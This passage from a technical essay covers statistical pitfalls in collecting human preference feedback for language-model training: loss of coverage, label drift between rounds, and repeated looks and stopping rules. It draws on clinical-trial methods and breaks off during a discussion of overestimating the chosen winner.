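*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of training on a fixed set of preferences. The paper calls DPO offline because it uses only the responses in the dataset. It calls PPO online because PPO also generates new responses during training, although it involves no new human labels.

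They proved that DPO needs much broader coverage, because its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of responses in the data. Suppose the data compare just two responses. One policy produces them 60% and 40% of the time. Another produces them 6% and 4% of the time, and the other 90% of the time it produces a third response that the starting model never gives. Both policies have the same DPO loss, so minimizing that loss does not rule out the second policy.

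PPO calculates its penalty on the responses that the policy generates, so the third response would make the penalty enormous. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most $2R/\tau$, and the data only have to cover policies within that distance. This helps, but a small distance doesn't guarantee good coverage. The policy that went from 1% to 50% brief responses moved only 1.6 nats and had a ratio of 50. If it had started from 0.01%, the distance would have been 3.9 nats and the ratio 5,000.

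Song and colleagues also added a PPO-style penalty to DPO, using unlabelled responses from the current policy. On Reddit summaries, this raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%, and its divergence fell from 69 to 49. Generating the extra responses takes computing time but no annotation. They keep the policy close to what the data cover, but they add no information about people's preferences outside that coverage.

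New labels can improve coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies DPO with a fresh batch of on-policy comparisons in each round. The first batch moves the policy closer to the target, so the policy generates more of the responses that the target would generate, and the next batch is more informative. The number of labels needed to reduce the error in the policy's parameters to $\varepsilon$ grows as $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Any method that uses only comparisons of the starting model's responses needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, which is about 43 times as many for $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants.

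The result supports collecting feedback in rounds under three conditions. Each batch has to be large enough to overcome poor initial coverage, since a small first batch may send the policy in the wrong direction. People's choices have to follow the Bradley–Terry model. The target policy also has to keep varying its responses in every feature that the reward depends on, which a policy that has settled on one style no longer does. On-policy rounds improve coverage of the responses the policy is moving towards, but coverage of those it has moved away from gets worse.

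A fixed dataset doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that it only shifts the work of exploring to whoever collects the data.

### How a style disappears

Suppose 10% of the starting model's responses are brief, and people like them as much as the others. The first reward model nevertheless scores them 1 point too low, perhaps because the first few annotators happened to prefer detail. The team trains a policy on these scores and collects 5,000 comparisons, or 10,000 responses, from it:

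| Penalty weight $\tau$ | Share of brief responses after training | Expected number in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 393 |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 148 |
| 0.2 | 0.07% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005% | 0.05 |

Annotators have a fair chance of correcting the mistake if they see 148 brief responses. With $\tau=0.1$, the chance of a brief response is about 1 in 200,000, so they will probably never see one, and all later labels will concern other styles. In the Michigan trial, by comparison, an infant's chance of conventional treatment never fell below 1 in 11 while randomisation lasted.

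The team may not notice that the style has been lost, because the reward model can still be very accurate on new on-policy comparisons. Restarting each round from the original model doesn't bring the style back, because training on the same low scores removes it again. Pooling old labels helps only if they contain better evidence than the first reward model drew from them.

Sometimes a style disappears because people actually dislike it, which means training has worked as intended. The later labels look the same when a style disappears for another reason.

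Hazards can become rare in a similar way. If one response in 2,000 contains a dangerous medical error, a round of 10,000 responses will include about five. If training reduces the rate to one in 50,000, most rounds will include none. That is good for users, but a reward model trained only on recent rounds will then lack examples of dangerous answers, and it may fail to penalise them if a later change brings them back. Finding no errors in a small sample also doesn't prove much. If a team checks 300 responses and finds none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

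Rare prompts and minority languages start with few labels. A language that accounts for 0.5% of prompts gets about 25 labels out of 5,000 under uniform sampling, too few to estimate a win rate to within 10 points. An adaptive rule may give it more labels or fewer. If the reward model can't distinguish good from bad answers in that language, it will predict splits near 50:50. Uncertainty sampling will then collect more pairs in that language, but a rule that favors pairs with large predicted score gaps will skip them unless it allows for uncertainty in the scores.

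Quality checks can remove a whole group of annotators. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two groups with opposite 70:30 preferences, 80% of annotators belong to the group that prefers detailed answers. A team that dismisses anyone who disagrees with the majority more than half the time will lose the entire smaller group, although its members are just as consistent as the rest. The detailed answer's share of choices will rise from 62% to 70%, and the remaining annotators will appear to agree more, which the team may take as a sign of better data.

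Most research on coverage is theoretical, so it isn't clear how often each of these losses happens in practice.

### Data chosen for another model

Data that one model selects for labelling may also suit its successor poorly. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested this on four text classification datasets with a support vector machine and two types of neural network. Each model started with a small random sample and repeatedly chose the examples it was least certain about. Lowell and colleagues then trained every model on every other model's selection, and repeated the experiment ten times.

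Once the selecting model had labels for a fifth of the pool, models trained on their own selections beat models trained on random examples in 10 of 12 cases. Models trained on another model's selections did worse than those trained on random examples in 14 of 24 cases. The differences were mostly a point or two and varied by model. One of the neural networks, an LSTM, did worse with other models' selections than with random examples in seven of eight cases. On movie reviews, its accuracy was 67.2% with random examples, 67.0% with its own selection and 65.1% with the support vector machine's selection.

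Transfer worked better when the task was to find names of people, places and organisations in text. In this task, with the same share of labels, examples selected by another model beat random examples in all four cases. Perhaps sentences with many names are informative for any model, whereas the hard cases in a classification task depend more on how a particular model processes the text.

*On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) observes that researchers rarely test whether actively chosen data help a second model. It quotes a 2009 survey by Burr Settles, who warned that such a dataset is "inherently tied to the model that was used to generate it". The small models in these experiments differed more from one another than successive versions of a language model usually do, so the loss between adjacent feedback rounds may be smaller. It could be larger when a team moves to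 a new base model and brings along several years of preference data. ActiveDPO found that the most useful preference pairs differed between two language models, which suggests that the problem persists.

A team can limit this risk by choosing part of every round at random. That part will not reflect the blind spots of the model used to choose the rest, whatever model comes next.

### What the remedies cost

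A sampling floor is the simplest protection. With 20 categories of prompts and a floor of 1%, each category can expect at least 50 of 5,000 labels. This reserves at most a fifth of the round, and it redirects fewer labels than that because the adaptive rule would have chosen some of these prompts anyway. Fifty labels give a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a slight decline. A floor of 5% would split all the labels equally and leave no room for adaptation. Floors also help later analysis, because no method can reliably estimate results for an arm whose chance of being sampled shrinks towards zero too quickly.

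A floor on an arm's sampling probability doesn't guarantee that the arm will receive a minimum number of labels. This makes little difference with thousands of labels, but it matters in a small study. Robertson and colleagues describe a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine that used the same play-the-winner rule as the Michigan trial, but only after a burn-in period that ensured enough control patients.

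Quotas, like those Meta used for its chat characters, guarantee a set number of prompts from each category, but filling them takes work. To get 200 prompts in a language that makes up 0.5% of traffic, a team has to search about 40,000 prompts and find annotators who speak the language. It should still sample at random within each category, so that it knows each prompt's probability of being selected.

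Neither method brings back a style that the policy has stopped using. A team could guarantee equal numbers of prompts in all 20 categories and still not get a brief answer in any of them. To get brief answers, it needs responses from another source, such as an older policy. If a tenth of the 5,000 comparisons pair a response from the current policy with one from the starting model, which is brief 10% of the time, about 50 of them will include a brief response. This uses 500 labels, many of them on lopsided pairs, which are less informative about score differences.

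Instructing the current policy to answer briefly is an efficient way to collect brief responses, since almost every response will be usable. However, a model that usually writes detailed answers may write worse brief ones than a model trained for brevity, and annotators would then reject the style because of a poor example. Responses from a different developer's model avoid this problem, but they differ in many other ways, so it is harder to tell what annotators are reacting to. For rare hazards, old harmful responses can replace those the policy no longer produces. Keeping their existing labels in the training data takes almost no effort, while collecting new labels requires someone to read the harmful text again.

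An exploration bonus adds points to responses whose scores are uncertain, so the policy tries them more often. It can find gaps that nobody thought to define as a category, and it doesn't reserve a fixed share of the labels. However, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that maximising the usual kind of bonus is computationally intractable even in simple settings, so their method trains on randomly drawn reward functions instead. A bonus may also expose annotators or users to strange responses that were chosen only because their scores are uncertain.

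*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that a team can do without such devices and follow its current best estimates. A KL penalty already provides some exploration. If scores differ by at most 1 point, the best policy under a penalty of weight $\tau$ can't reduce any response's probability by more than a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$. With $\tau=1$ that factor is 2.7, and every style stays in the data. With $\tau=0.1$ it is about 22,000, and the guarantee does little for a team that can afford 5,000 labels.

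Most teams could reasonably set a minimum allocation for each prompt category they can name and add a few hundred comparisons per round with responses from other policies. Together these might take 10% to 25% of the labels. The share should be higher in early rounds, when the reward model's mistakes are largest and a style is easiest to lose.

### Dropping an arm on purpose

Sometimes a team should stop collecting data on an arm. Investigators routinely do this in multi-arm multi-stage trials, which compare several treatments with a shared control group. At each planned interim analysis, they drop treatments that have not reached a preset threshold, while the control group continues. TAILoR, for example, dropped two of its three doses halfway. I-SPY 2, a cancer trial, also lets successful treatments "graduate" and adds new ones as they become available. Robertson and colleagues consider this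 arguably its main feature, more than its adaptive randomisation.

The two American ECMO trials show how a declared threshold can make a difference. Both ended by giving every infant ECMO. The Michigan rule had no minimum for the losing arm. The Harvard rule required four deaths before an arm closed, so ten infants had been assigned to conventional treatment by the time the investigators closed that arm.

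Suppose a team compares several checkpoints with the same baseline and announces that it will give each one 200 comparisons and drop any that wins fewer than 80. It can calculate in advance that a checkpoint as good as the baseline has about a 0.2% chance of being dropped, and that one with a true win rate of 35% has about a 92% chance. A different rule might in practice stop sampling any checkpoint with three or fewer wins in its first ten comparisons, without anyone deciding to drop it. That rule would abandon a checkpoint as good as the baseline 17% of the time.

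A team that drops an arm by a declared rule knows when it did so, how much evidence it had, and which later claims no longer cover that arm. It can also schedule later tests of the arm, for instance by giving a dropped style 50 comparisons every third round in case users' tastes have changed.

Dropping prompts calls for more caution than dropping models. A team that drops a checkpoint doesn't release it, but users will keep writing in a language after the team stops labelling prompts in it. Dropping the language therefore changes the estimand, because the win rate then covers only users of the languages the team kept.

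## Drift between rounds

Drift is a change in annotators, instructions or prompts that alters labels even when the responses are equally good. It can lead a team to a false conclusion about which arm is better, even if every arm is kept in every round. Drift is most harmful when the allocation changes at the same time.

Suppose a team tests two equally good frozen checkpoints, A and B, against the same frozen reference model. In round one, each wins 40% of its comparisons. The team then tells annotators to stop rewarding long answers. The reference model is wordy, so in round two both checkpoints win 60%. The team collects 1,000 labels in each round, split 50:50 between A and B in round one and 80:20 in round two, perhaps because it wants more training data on A.

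| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Round one | 200 wins in 500 (40%) | 200 wins in 500 (40%) |
| Round two | 480 wins in 800 (60%) | 120 wins in 200 (60%) |
| Pooled | 680 wins in 1,300 (52.3%) | 320 wins in 700 (45.7%) |

The pooled figures put A 6.6 points ahead, although the checkpoints tied in both rounds. A got 61.5% of its labels in the second round, when wins were easier, and B got only 28.6%. The false gap equals the drift multiplied by the difference between those shares:

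$$0.20\times(0.615-0.286)=0.066$$

There would be no gap if either the win rates or the split had stayed the same in both rounds, even if that split were 80:20. Collecting more labels doesn't remove the gap. A standard test with a nominal false positive rate of 2.5% would have a rate of about 80% here. An adaptive rule can then compound the error. For example, Thompson sampling on the pooled totals would give A more than 99% of the labels in round three.

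The team can avoid this by comparing A with B within each round and averaging the two differences, which are both zero. Doing so raises the standard error only from 2.3 to 2.4 points.

ICH describes time trends as perhaps the most concerning problem with response-adaptive randomisation. Robertson and colleagues are less worried, citing simulations in which success rates had to change by more than about 25 percentage points to seriously raise the false positive rate of rules designed to benefit patients. That may be reassuring for a trial with 100 patients, but feedback teams have far more data, which shrinks the standard error without shrinking the false gap. With 20,000 labels per round and the same splits, a drift of five points would produce a gap of 1.6 points, or about three standard errors.

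### What changes between rounds

Some of the clearest evidence that collection methods affect labels comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), in which people chose between two paths for a delivery vehicle in a grid game. Everyone learned the same scoring rules. The vehicle loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. A person could sensibly compare the paths by adding up the points each has earned or by judging how far each departs from the best possible decisions. These two methods can disagree if one path has picked up some coins while the other heads for the goal.

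The researchers randomly assigned people to different interfaces, training and questions:

- **Interface.** One group saw each path's points total, another saw its distance from the best decisions, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but their choices moved towards whichever number was on the screen. Each group had about 40 people.
- **Training.** Teaching people either method shifted their choices towards it, with ten people per group.
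- **Wording.** Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small shift towards points totals. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, a third wording significantly shifted choices towards a standard that the researchers hadn't been aiming for.
- **Fatigue.** Some people learned a method in one game and then judged paths in another. The points method carried over, but the harder method didn't. People who had learned the harder one reported more trouble focusing, and the researchers suspect that they were tired.

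The training and wording groups were tiny, and choosing paths under known scoring rules is very different from judging a chatbot's answers, so the size of these effects probably won't carry over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to bring people's choices closer to the model that the training algorithm assumes. Doing this may well improve the training data, but doing it between rounds also creates drift.

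Nie and colleagues report that Meta changed the specific questions it asked annotators about responses as the product gained features and new failures appeared. Two questions stayed throughout: whether the response was a needless refusal and whether it repeated a template. The team therefore has a continuous series of answers for only those two questions.

Turnover among annotators can change the results even when nobody changes their mind, because people differ in their preferences. In the earlier example of two groups with opposite 70:30 preferences, raising the first group's share of labels from 50% to 80% raises the detailed answer's win rate from 50% to 62%. Annotators can also change their judgments as they learn what the work is for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people did so when they believed their judgments would shape an AI system, sometimes overriding their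 own views to teach it a norm. Annotators may also develop shortcuts with practice, such as the quick check for copied sentences that Ziegler's team suspected its labellers of using.

New prompts can shift a win rate without any change in the annotators. In the earlier example, the overall win rate rose from 50% to 57.5% when coding's share of prompts rose from a fifth to a half. Meta periodically refreshed the prompts it used to calculate reward-model win rates, so some of the change in those rates between versions may have come from the prompts.

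Rising standards are harder to demonstrate, because the responses improve at the same time. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022) point out in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* that patients' expectations in antidepressant trials can influence their results even on a placebo, and that these expectations may rise when a promising drug joins the trial. Similarly, an annotator used to excellent answers may reject one that seemed fine a year ago. This should matter most for ratings on an absolute scale. When annotators choose between two responses, stricter standards apply to both and largely cancel out, unless annotators have become stricter about something on which the responses differ, such as factual errors.

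### Platform trials and earlier control patients

A platform trial tests several treatments against a shared control group and lets treatments join and leave, sometimes over many years. If a treatment joins in year three, the control patients randomised while it is available are its concurrent controls, and those randomised before it joined are its non-concurrent controls. Including the earlier patients makes the control group larger, but their illness or care may have been different.

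A trial's allocation can change even if nobody looks at the results. FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), a revised draft, gives an example in which about 41% of patients go to the control group and 29% to each of two drugs. When a third drug joins, the shares become 37% for the control group and 21% for each drug. The draft recommends accounting for this by analysing the periods as separate strata or by weighting patients by the inverse of their assignment probability. A feedback team that adds a third checkpoint in round two needs to account for the change in the same way.

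FDA recommends that platform trials generally use only concurrent controls for their primary comparisons, which excludes control patients enrolled before the treatment arm was added. In *The Revised FDA Draft Guidance on Master Protocols*, Viele (2026), a statistician at a trial-design consultancy, agrees with that default but argues that the earlier patients can sometimes add useful information. Viele describes two ways to include them. Historical borrowing treats them like data from a previous trial, and works well only if the control group's results have stayed about the same. Time modelling allows results to change, as long as the differences between arms stay constant. Viele considers constant differences between arms more likely than stable control results.

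Time modelling needs an older treatment that was open in both periods. Suppose 40% of control patients recover in period one and 50% in period two, while the older treatment's recovery rate rises from 60% to 70%. A new treatment joins in period two, and 60% of its patients recover. Compared with concurrent controls, its benefit is 10 points. Pooling equal numbers of old and new controls would give a control rate of 45% and a benefit of 15 points, which is too high. The model instead estimates the control rate in period two as

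$$\tilde y_{02}=(1-\varrho)\,\bar y_{02}+\varrho\,\big[\bar y_{01}+(\bar y_{12}-\bar y_{11})\big]$$

Here $\bar y_{ks}$ is the average result for arm $k$ in period $s$, with 0 for control and 1 for the older treatment. The bracketed term is the old controls' 40% plus the older treatment's 10-point rise, which gives the correct 50%. The weight $\varrho$ depends on the sample sizes. If these four groups are the same size, $\varrho$ is one quarter, and the variance of the estimated control rate falls by a quarter.

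If the older treatment's recovery rate had stayed at 60%, the bracket would give 40%, and the model would overstate the new treatment's benefit by 2.5 points. In some simulations by Bofill Roig and colleagues where trends differed between arms, a test with an intended false positive rate of 2.5% had an actual rate above 10%. Trends that are equal on one scale can also differ on another. In Bradley–Terry scores, a rise from 50% to 60% equals a rise from 80% to about 86%, so correcting both win rates by the same number of percentage points would be wrong.

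Unequal drift seems especially likely in human feedback collection. For example, telling raters to stop rewarding long answers will help a checkpoint that writes short answers more than one that writes long ones.

Dropping arms causes a further problem, even without drift. Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig (2025), in *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials with an interim analysis*, studied trials that decide whether to stop the older treatment just as the new one joins. If the older treatment stops, nothing links the two periods, so the old controls don't affect the model's estimate. If it continues, that may be partly because the old controls did badly by chance, and the new treatment is then compared against a benchmark that includes those unlucky results. If each group has 100 patients, the older treatment has no effect, and the rule is to stop it if it is behind,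 their formula implies that the new treatment will look about 1.4 points too good whenever the older one continues. They propose subtracting an estimate of this bias, which in their simulations removed much of the error and still gave more power than using concurrent controls alone.

The debate over reusing data from earlier control patients exists because control patients are scarce and a trial can't re-enrol someone as they were three years ago. But a feedback team can have an old checkpoint answer this week's prompts and have this week's annotators judge the answers. It should nearly always do that instead of reusing old labels for a comparison.

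### Keeping rounds comparable

Within each round, the team should hold the split between arms constant and assign prompts and annotators at random. Drift during the round then affects about the same share of each arm's labels. Bofill Roig and colleagues recommend randomising in blocks, which keeps the arms balanced over time. At an 80:20 split, each block of 20 labels would contain 16 for A and four for B. If the split changes after every label, the false gap from the two-round example can arise within a single round. ICH therefore suggests changing the split at only one or a few interim analyses. Random assignment protects comparisons between arms, but it doesn't show whether drift has occurred or make a win rate from March comparable with one from June.

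A team can also use randomisation to measure the effect of a planned change. Before adopting new instructions, it can give them to a random half of its annotators for one round while the rest keep the old ones. With 500 labels in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, or more if annotators vary a lot.

Comparing each version with the same reference model links the rounds. Meta's team used GPT-4o this way before launch, but the prompts and annotators may have changed over those months, so part of the rise in win rate from version 3 (37.4%) to version 7 (46.2%) could be drift. The team also compared each version directly with its predecessor, which offers a rough check. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rise against GPT-4o implies that versions 4 to 7 won an average of 52.3% of these direct comparisons. The reported win rates ranged from 50.2% to 52.5%,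 so they match that average only if most were near the top of the range. Sampling error could easily explain a mismatch this small.

To detect drift directly, the team needs to compare a second frozen model with the reference in every round. If that win rate moves by more than chance would explain, the prompts, annotators or instructions may have changed, since both models are fixed. A reference becomes less useful as the policy improves, because telling a 95% win rate from a 97% one takes many labels. A competitor's model may change or disappear, so a checkpoint whose weights the team holds is a safer reference.

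An anchor set is a fixed set of comparisons, with the same prompts and responses, that annotators relabel in every round, so a change in its labels can't come from a change in prompts. The team can track, for example, how often annotators choose the shorter response. With 300 comparisons labelled once per round, the standard error of the change between two rounds is up to 4 points, so a 20-point shift would be obvious, but a 5-point shift could be chance. The team should also check each category separately, because a shift towards brevity on coding prompts can cancel out an opposite shift on personal advice in the overall rate.

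Old and new labels can disagree even without drift. If people split 70:30 on a pair, two randomly chosen annotators will agree 58% of the time. The team therefore needs some duplicate labels from within a round to know how much agreement to expect. It should hide the anchor comparisons among ordinary ones and give them to people who haven't seen them before, since an annotator who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it.

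Anchor sets also become less useful over time. A change in standards that moves a 50:50 pair to 60:40 would move a 95:5 pair only to about 97:3, so a set of mostly early responses that now lose easily will barely show the change. It also can't show drift in how raters judge new kinds of response that it doesn't contain. Replacing a quarter of the set each round keeps it current and leaves three quarters for comparison with the previous round.

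Finally, the team should analyse the results by round, averaging the within-round differences with weights it fixed in advance. Robertson and colleagues report that this kind of stratified analysis can eliminate the extra false positives caused by time trends, though it may require a larger sample. It doesn't correct for drift within a round if the split also changes during that round. If A appears only in round one and B only in round two, there is no within-round difference between them to average. The team would then need a third model present in both rounds, and would have to assume that drift affected all three equally.

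Together, the anchor set and the pair of frozen models narrow down the cause of a change:

| What changed | Anchor set | Two frozen models on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the policy | Steady | Steady |
| The mix of prompts | Steady | May shift |
| Annotators, instructions or interface | May shift | May shift |
| What people want | May shift | May shift |

### When preferences really change

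The last two rows are the same, so these checks can't distinguish a change in how people label from a change in what they want. In the delivery game the distinction was easy to make, because everyone had learned the same scoring rules and the groups differed only in how they applied them. Annotators who judge a chatbot's answers have their own goals, and there is no scoring rule to check them against.

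Other evidence can help distinguish a real change in preferences from an effect of new instructions. If a dated log shows that the team changed its instructions on the day the shift began, the instructions are the likely cause. A real change in preferences should also appear among long-serving annotators working under the old instructions, and among users who have never seen any instructions. A randomised test on users is especially useful, although it measures what they do, which may differ from what they would choose on reflection.

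Comparing arms within rounds is right in either case if the shift affects both arms equally. If it doesn't, an average over rounds can mislead. Suppose A trails B by 5 points in round one and leads by 10 in round two, for an average lead of 2.5 points. If the first round's annotators misunderstood the task, or if users' tastes have since changed, the best estimate for a release today is a 10-point lead. If the second round's instructions were faulty, the best estimate is a 5-point deficit. The team has to decide which labels reflect the preferences specified in its estimand, which should include a date.

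How a team interprets drift also affects training. Suppose users who enjoyed emojis a year ago have grown tired of them, and the response with more emojis now wins 45% of anchor comparisons, down from 60%. If the team treats this as annotator error and adjusts the new labels back to the old level, it will train the next policy on outdated preferences. It should instead give the old labels on emojis less weight or pay for new ones.

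## Repeated looks, stopping rules and picking a winner

Even if nothing drifts, a team can reach a false conclusion by testing too often. Suppose it compares a frozen checkpoint with a frozen reference that is exactly as good. It collects 1,000 labels a round for five rounds, tests all the labels so far after each round, and announces a difference as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. (The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equal.)

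A single test would be wrong 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five is wrong is about 14%. It would be 23% if the tests were independent, but each look reuses the labels from earlier ones. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, a historical essay, reports that McPherson's article gave a figure of nearly 20% for ten looks, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look would bring it back to 5%. A team that could keep testing forever would be certain to find a difference eventually.

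Stopping at the first significant result also causes the upward bias described earlier. If the first look comes after 1,000 labels, a win rate has to be at least 53.1% to be significant, so a checkpoint that truly wins 51% can only be significant at that look if its estimate is at least two points too high.

### Boundaries for planned looks

Trial statisticians deal with this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a textbook chapter, gives the p-value thresholds for five equally spaced looks under the two best-known rules, Pocock's from 1977 and O'Brien and Fleming's from 1979. Both keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. The table adds the win rates they would require with 1,000 labels per round:

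| Labels so far | Pocock threshold | Win rate needed | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | Win rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0158 | 53.8% | 0.000005 | 57.2% |
| 2,000 | 0.0158 | 52.7% | 0.0013 | 53.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.0158 | 52.2% | 0.0085 | 52.4% |
| 4,000 | 0.0158 | 51.9% | 0.0228 | 51.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.0158 | 51.7% | 0.0417 | 51.4% |

Pocock's rule uses the same p-value threshold at every look. The formulas in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* imply that O'Brien and Fleming's rule instead requires the same lead at each one. Here the checkpoint must win about 72 more comparisons than half the total, which means winning about 57% of 1,000 comparisons after one round but only about 51% of 5,000 after five.

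To have a 90% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52.3%, the team needs about 5,000 labels if it tests only once, at the end. O'Brien–Fleming raises the maximum to about 5,130 but uses only about 3,750 on average if the checkpoint really is that good, because the team can often stop early. Pocock uses fewer on average, about 3,400, but its maximum is about 6,040, and the team will usually have to collect all of them if the models are equal. Under Pocock's rule, a final p-value of 0.03 also doesn't count as significant, though it would have if the team had tested only at the end.

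O'Brien–Fleming suits most feedback programmes better because it is very strict at the early looks. In the first round the instructions and the pipeline are still new, so a striking result may well come from a bug. The simpler Haybittle–Peto rule, which requires p < 0.001 at the first four looks and p < 0.05 at the last, is also strict early but holds the overall error rate only approximately.

These boundaries apply to one pair of frozen models. If the team retrains the policy every round and tests each new version on fresh labels, it is testing five different hypotheses. If no version differs from the reference, the chance of at least one false positive is the full 23%, and the team has to divide the 5% among the tests to keep the overall chance at or below 5%.

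### Alpha spending

Vendors deliver late, and rounds come out at different sizes. Alpha spending handles this by treating the false positive rate, which statisticians write as $\alpha$, as a budget. The team fixes in advance how much of the budget it may have used by the time it has collected a fraction $t$ of the planned labels. One common spending function behaves much like Pocock's rule:

$$\alpha(t)=0.05\,\ln\big(1+(e-1)\,t\big)$$

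Say the first delivery contains 1,400 of 5,000 planned labels, so $t=0.28$. The function gives a false-positive allowance of 0.0196, which is the p-value threshold for the first look. At the second look, after 2,500 labels, the total allowance is 0.0310. The difference, 0.0114, is the allowed probability of a false positive at the second look but not the first. Because the two looks share labels, the p-value threshold for the second look is about 0.017.

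*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* explains that the looks need not be equally spaced or exactly timed. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* adds that investigators can even change the number of looks during a trial, provided they specified the spending function beforehand. They still need a reason unconnected with the results, so the 5% guarantee doesn't apply if a team brings a look forward because its checkpoint is nearly ahead.

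### Stopping for futility

Sometimes the interim results show that a checkpoint has almost no chance of winning. Suppose the team is using the O'Brien–Fleming boundary and the checkpoint has won 49% of the first 2,000 comparisons. To succeed at the end, it must win 53.1% of the remaining 3,000. If its true win rate is the 52.3% the team hoped for, it has about a 20% chance of doing so. If it is still at 49% after 3,000 labels, the chance of success is below 1%, and the last 2,000 labels are probably better used elsewhere.

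Stopping for futility can't create a false claim of success, but it can lead a team to abandon a good model. Investigators therefore plan these boundaries too, often with a beta-spending function, which spreads the allowed risk of missing a real effect across the looks.

When results are close, the choice of boundary can determine whether a trial stops. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* replayed a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, under different stopping rules. The outcome was the hazard ratio, which is the rate of progression or death under one treatment divided by the rate under the other, and values below 1 counted as success. The Pocock-type design would have stopped the trial for futility at its second look, after 335 events, because the ratio was 0.88 and the limit was 0.85. The O'Brien–Fleming-type design had its second look after fewer events, and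 the trial would have continued because the ratio was then 0.87 and the limit was 0.88.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

A team that watches a dashboard all day has no schedule of looks, so it needs a test that stays valid whenever the team stops collecting feedback.

An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on the checkpoint before every label. Each bet stakes a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the gambler's current money at even odds, so a win multiplies it by $1+\lambda$ and a loss by $1-\lambda$. If the checkpoint's true win rate is 50% or lower, the gambler's expected wealth can never exceed $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, because if more than one gambler in 20 got there and quit, their average wealth would be above $1. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however often the team looks. The team can therefore check after each label and declare the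 checkpoint better when the wealth reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of doing so if the checkpoint is not better.

How fast the gambler reaches $20 depends on the stake. If the checkpoint keeps winning 60% of comparisons, a gambler who stakes 10% of their money each time gets there after about 200 labels, and one who stakes 20% needs about 150. One who stakes half loses money in the long run, even though the checkpoint is better. Since nobody knows the right stake beforehand, practical methods average over several gamblers with different stakes. A one-sided test at the 5% level with a single planned look would need only about 70 labels at that win rate.

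A confidence sequence extends the idea to estimation by running such bets against every possible win rate and keeping the rates against which no bet has yet made a large profit. There is a 95% probability that the resulting intervals all contain the true win rate, however often the team looks. After 5,000 labels, with a win rate near 50%, an ordinary 95% interval is about ±1.4 points. Pocock's correction for five looks widens it to ±1.7, and a standard confidence sequence, tuned to be narrowest at that point, gives ±2.1. A confidence sequence would take about 2.4 times as many labels to match the ordinary interval's width. Planned boundaries are therefore better for a team that looks only once a round, while confidence sequences suit constant monitoring or a programme with no fixed end.

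The bets still rest on assumptions. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses them to compare models on adaptively chosen prompts. Its proof requires that preferences on a given prompt don't drift over time and that every prompt in the target population has some chance of selection. The predictions don't have to be accurate, because a poor prediction leads to a poor bet, which delays the answer without making it less trustworthy.

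### Ranking several models at once

Repeated looks produce more false claims when the target is a whole ranking than when it is one pair. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 test questions and checked the ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false statement about the ranks in 30% to 51% of runs. With only one planned look, the same methods erred in less than 4% of runs. A method that combines bets on every pair of models erred in 1.6% of the runs with 200 checks, though it can certify less than standard methods at an early planned look.

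That method needs every model to answer the same questions. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces SERPANT, a procedure for human comparisons between pairs of models. It keeps a separate running bet for each claim of the form "model A is better than model B" and uses earlier results to choose the next pair, much as in a tournament. An evaluator can check the results at any time and stop collecting once the evidence is strong enough. SERPANT guarantees that the chance of making even one false claim, across all pairs and all times, stays below a chosen level. It can also identify the top few models without ranking the rest.

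To limit the chance that any of the claims is wrong, Gu and colleagues divide the allowed error rate equally among them. Ten models give 90 ordered pairs, so for a 5% overall rate each gambler must turn $1 into $1,800 instead of $20. Wealth grows exponentially when one model is better, so this takes only about two and a half times as many labels on a pair. The procedure then infers some comparisons by transitivity, concluding that A is better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C. This saves labels if the models have a consistent order, but it would give the wrong answer for a cycle like the one described earlier.

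*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) calls for sequential testing in model selection and throughout development, because a fixed test size is too large for some questions and too small for others. Khosravi and Huo point out that this approach uses Pocock boundaries at scheduled looks and doesn't correct for the number of pairs compared, so it suits a single comparison better than a full ranking.

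Rankings that account for uncertainty often don't identify a clear winner. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have had any true rank from 1 to 29.

### The luck of the winner

A team that looks at each model's results only once can still overestimate the model it picks as best. Suppose a team compares each of ten checkpoints with a reference 1,000 times, and all ten are exactly as good as the reference. Each observed win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the highest of the ten is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate of 50%, or about 52.4%.

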